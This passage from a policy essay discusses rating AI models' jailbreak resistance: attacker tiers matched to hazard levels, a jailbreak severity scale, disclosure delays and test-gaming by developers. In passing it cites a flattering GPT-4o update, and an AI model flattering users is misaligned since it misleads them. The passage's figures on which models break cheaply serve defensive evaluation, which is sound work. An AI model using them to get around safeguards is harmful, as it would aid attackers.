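The two passes with factors are less secure than they look. The $14,200 bound would be nearer $1,100 for an attacker who screens first, and a third of that is about $370, well below $2,500. "No jailbreak found" would be a fairer entry than "pass" for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

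A partial factor is therefore best used for a provisional verdict on a new model. Testers should replace it with the result of a real expert's attack as soon as they have one.

### More dangerous help, stronger attackers

An AI system that could help kill thousands of people should withstand a stronger attacker than one that could do only minor harm, just as a grandstand needs a larger margin against collapse than a barn. The table gives an illustrative rule.

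| Worst plausible result of a jailbreak | Strongest attacker the system must withstand |
|---|---|
| Embarrassment, such as a rude limerick | Casual |
| Harm to one person or company, such as leaked customer records | Persistent |
| Harm to many people, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's network | Skilled |
| Mass casualties | Well funded |

Testers would choose the row by measuring what the model can do with its safeguards off. If Model G can write only simple scripts, its pass against the persistent attacker may be enough. If it can plan an attack on a hospital's network, it fails the requirement.

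The large developers already follow a looser version of this rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how member companies set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model that crosses one could otherwise enable serious harm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that the companies write these rules themselves. It proposes that government agencies define common hazard levels and the safeguards each one requires, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. With a ladder of attackers, such levels could include a requirement that outsiders could test.

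The standard in the last row of the table would be very hard to meet. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and its team is much smaller than one a government could assemble. A regulator who adopted the rule would probably have to accept other protections for the most capable models, such as restricting them to vetted users.

### Grading the jailbreaks themselves

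Testers who find a jailbreak also need to rate its severity. Anthropic drafted a scale for hacking jailbreaks in mid-2026, after the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and it is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

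The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have (capability gain)?
- On how many different tasks or targets does it work (breadth)?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack (ease of weaponization)?
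- How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique (discoverability)?

Raters add the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

The capability gain depends on when someone assesses it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbroken model that found it would have given attackers something no other tool could. A model that finds it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak's rating drops to CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing.

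Two of the four questions, capability gain and breadth, describe the consequences, so they could help choose the row in the table above. The other two describe how strong an attacker has to be, which the ladder already measures. Adding all four scores mixes consequences with attacker strength, as the smartcard points mix discovery with repetition. A powerful technique known only to one discreet researcher could then get the same provisional level as a much weaker one that anybody can copy, although the powerful one calls for a fix before others learn of it and the weaker one may already be in use.

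The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's November proposal for grading jailbreaks closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS and in two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely it is that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Security teams use it alongside CVSS because attackers never exploit many of the flaws with high severity scores. A jailbreak's grade would also not show how likely attackers are to use it.

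### Can anyone calibrate the factors?

Structural engineers can calibrate their partial factors against long experience, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks on AI systems. A critic could fairly say that multiplying by 25 and dividing by 3 makes a guess look more rigorous than it is.

The criticism is right that a pass shouldn't be converted into a probability that the system will survive the year. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't know the distribution of terrorists either, and it still tells plant owners which attackers to prepare for. The $100 budget and the factors can likewise be a published decision about how much margin to require, so that people who think the margin is too small can argue about a definite number.

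Testers could also improve the factors with experience. Suppose they record the estimated effort needed to attack each of 40 models and later learn how much effort the first successful attackers actually spent. They could then choose a factor that would have been large enough in 36 of the 40 cases. This method would fail if attackers suddenly became much better, and the records would miss successful attackers who keep quiet. The records would still be better evidence than one expert's results on two models.

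### Do the ratings expire too quickly?

A newly published jailbreak could invalidate a pass. The developer may also change the safeguards, for better or worse, without changing the model's name. So a certificate that a buyer keeps on file for three years would be harmful.

Publishers of AI ratings have partly adapted to this. Gray Swan runs each new release through its benchmarks and has published 78 model reports. Artificial Analysis labels the figures in its launch article as results at launch and directs readers to a live leaderboard. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out. But an old model that customers still use also needs a new test when attacks improve.

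The margin can help set an expiry date. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of breaking a given model halves every six months. A reduced cost of $4,700 would fall below the required $2,500 after about five and a half months, so that model's rating should expire before then. If the reduced cost were $20,000, the rating could last 18 months. Either rating should end at once if someone publishes a working jailbreak that the weaker attackers could copy.

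The ordinary-use half of the rating should stay accurate longer than the adversarial half, because ordinary users don't study the model in order to defeat it. It still needs a date, because people's requests change and an update can suddenly change the model's answers, as happened with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Will developers tune their models to the test?

Developers will work towards a pass once it is worth money. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target. FAR.AI has seen a mild form of this. It expects jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to work less well because developers block the exact wording, so it rewrites each technique before using it.

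Testers can guard against this by publishing descriptions of the attackers but keeping the attacks secret, as Gray Swan and MLCommons do with their test material. They can also draw a new random sample for each test. FAR.AI's pool of more than 100 million combinations is too large for a developer to block one by one, and making a model resist the whole pool would make it safer against those techniques. FAR.AI also suggests using its method to generate material for improving safeguards.

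Even with secrecy and fresh samples, a model could resist all 67 techniques in the pool and fail against one outside it. Testers should therefore hold some techniques back and compare their success rate with that of the known techniques. A large difference would suggest that the developer had tuned the model to the known ones.

Developers may also be tempted to stop as soon as they reach the pass mark. The check with factors requires a measured cost of at least $7,500, so someone who sees only "pass" can't distinguish a model that costs $7,600 to break from one that costs $76,000. The rating should show the measured cost next to the verdict.

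### Buyers want one number

A purchasing officer with an afternoon to spare won't study four severity levels and four attackers for every model on the market.

But people who buy safes can use a label such as TRTL-30. Model G's label could read "Persistent; 3 serious failures per million; 0.4% over-refusal". It would fit in a comparison table, and each part has a meaning the buyer can check, unlike a combined score of 86.7.

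Buyers who want only a yes or no can get one from a rule that sets a limit on each measure. A hospital association, for example, could require resistance to the skilled attacker, at most one serious failure per million uses and no more than 1% over-refusal. The purchasing officer would then only need to check which systems meet all three. Unlike an average, this rule doesn't let good behaviour in ordinary use make up for weak defences. However, somebody has to choose the three limits, and a small company with unusual needs may find that nobody has chosen suitable ones.

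### Does the ladder help attackers?

A public table of weak systems could also help criminals choose which one to use. Someone planning a cyberattack could read FAR.AI's leaderboard and choose Grok 4.5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for a similar reason, keeps secret the details of the hypothetical attacker that nuclear plants must be able to defend against.

This worry is fairly weak at the lower rungs. An attacker with $58 and the right software could have found out about Grok without the leaderboard, and an attacker with no money could have tried a public jailbreak on several models in an evening. Buyers, who don't routinely attack systems, learn far more from the table than attackers do. The worry is more serious at the upper rungs, where a criminal group could learn from a published failure that a costly search would eventually succeed. Testers could reasonably publish the rung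 and withhold the hazard and the technique until the developer has had time to respond.

FAR.AI did something close to this. It gave developers an unredacted version of its report before publication and offers that version to governments, safety institutes and established researchers on request. The public version leaves out operational details about the successful jailbreaks.

Withholding a result works only if the developer then fixes the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers, gets uneven responses. The developers listen, but they dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. A tester who waits for the developer's agreement may wait indefinitely, so the delay needs a fixed limit, such as 90 days, and both sides need to agree on a severity scale beforehand.

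Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer can release a better version but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, however long publication is delayed. Publication then helps attackers for as long as those copies exist. However, every company that runs a copy also learns of the risk and can add its own filters.
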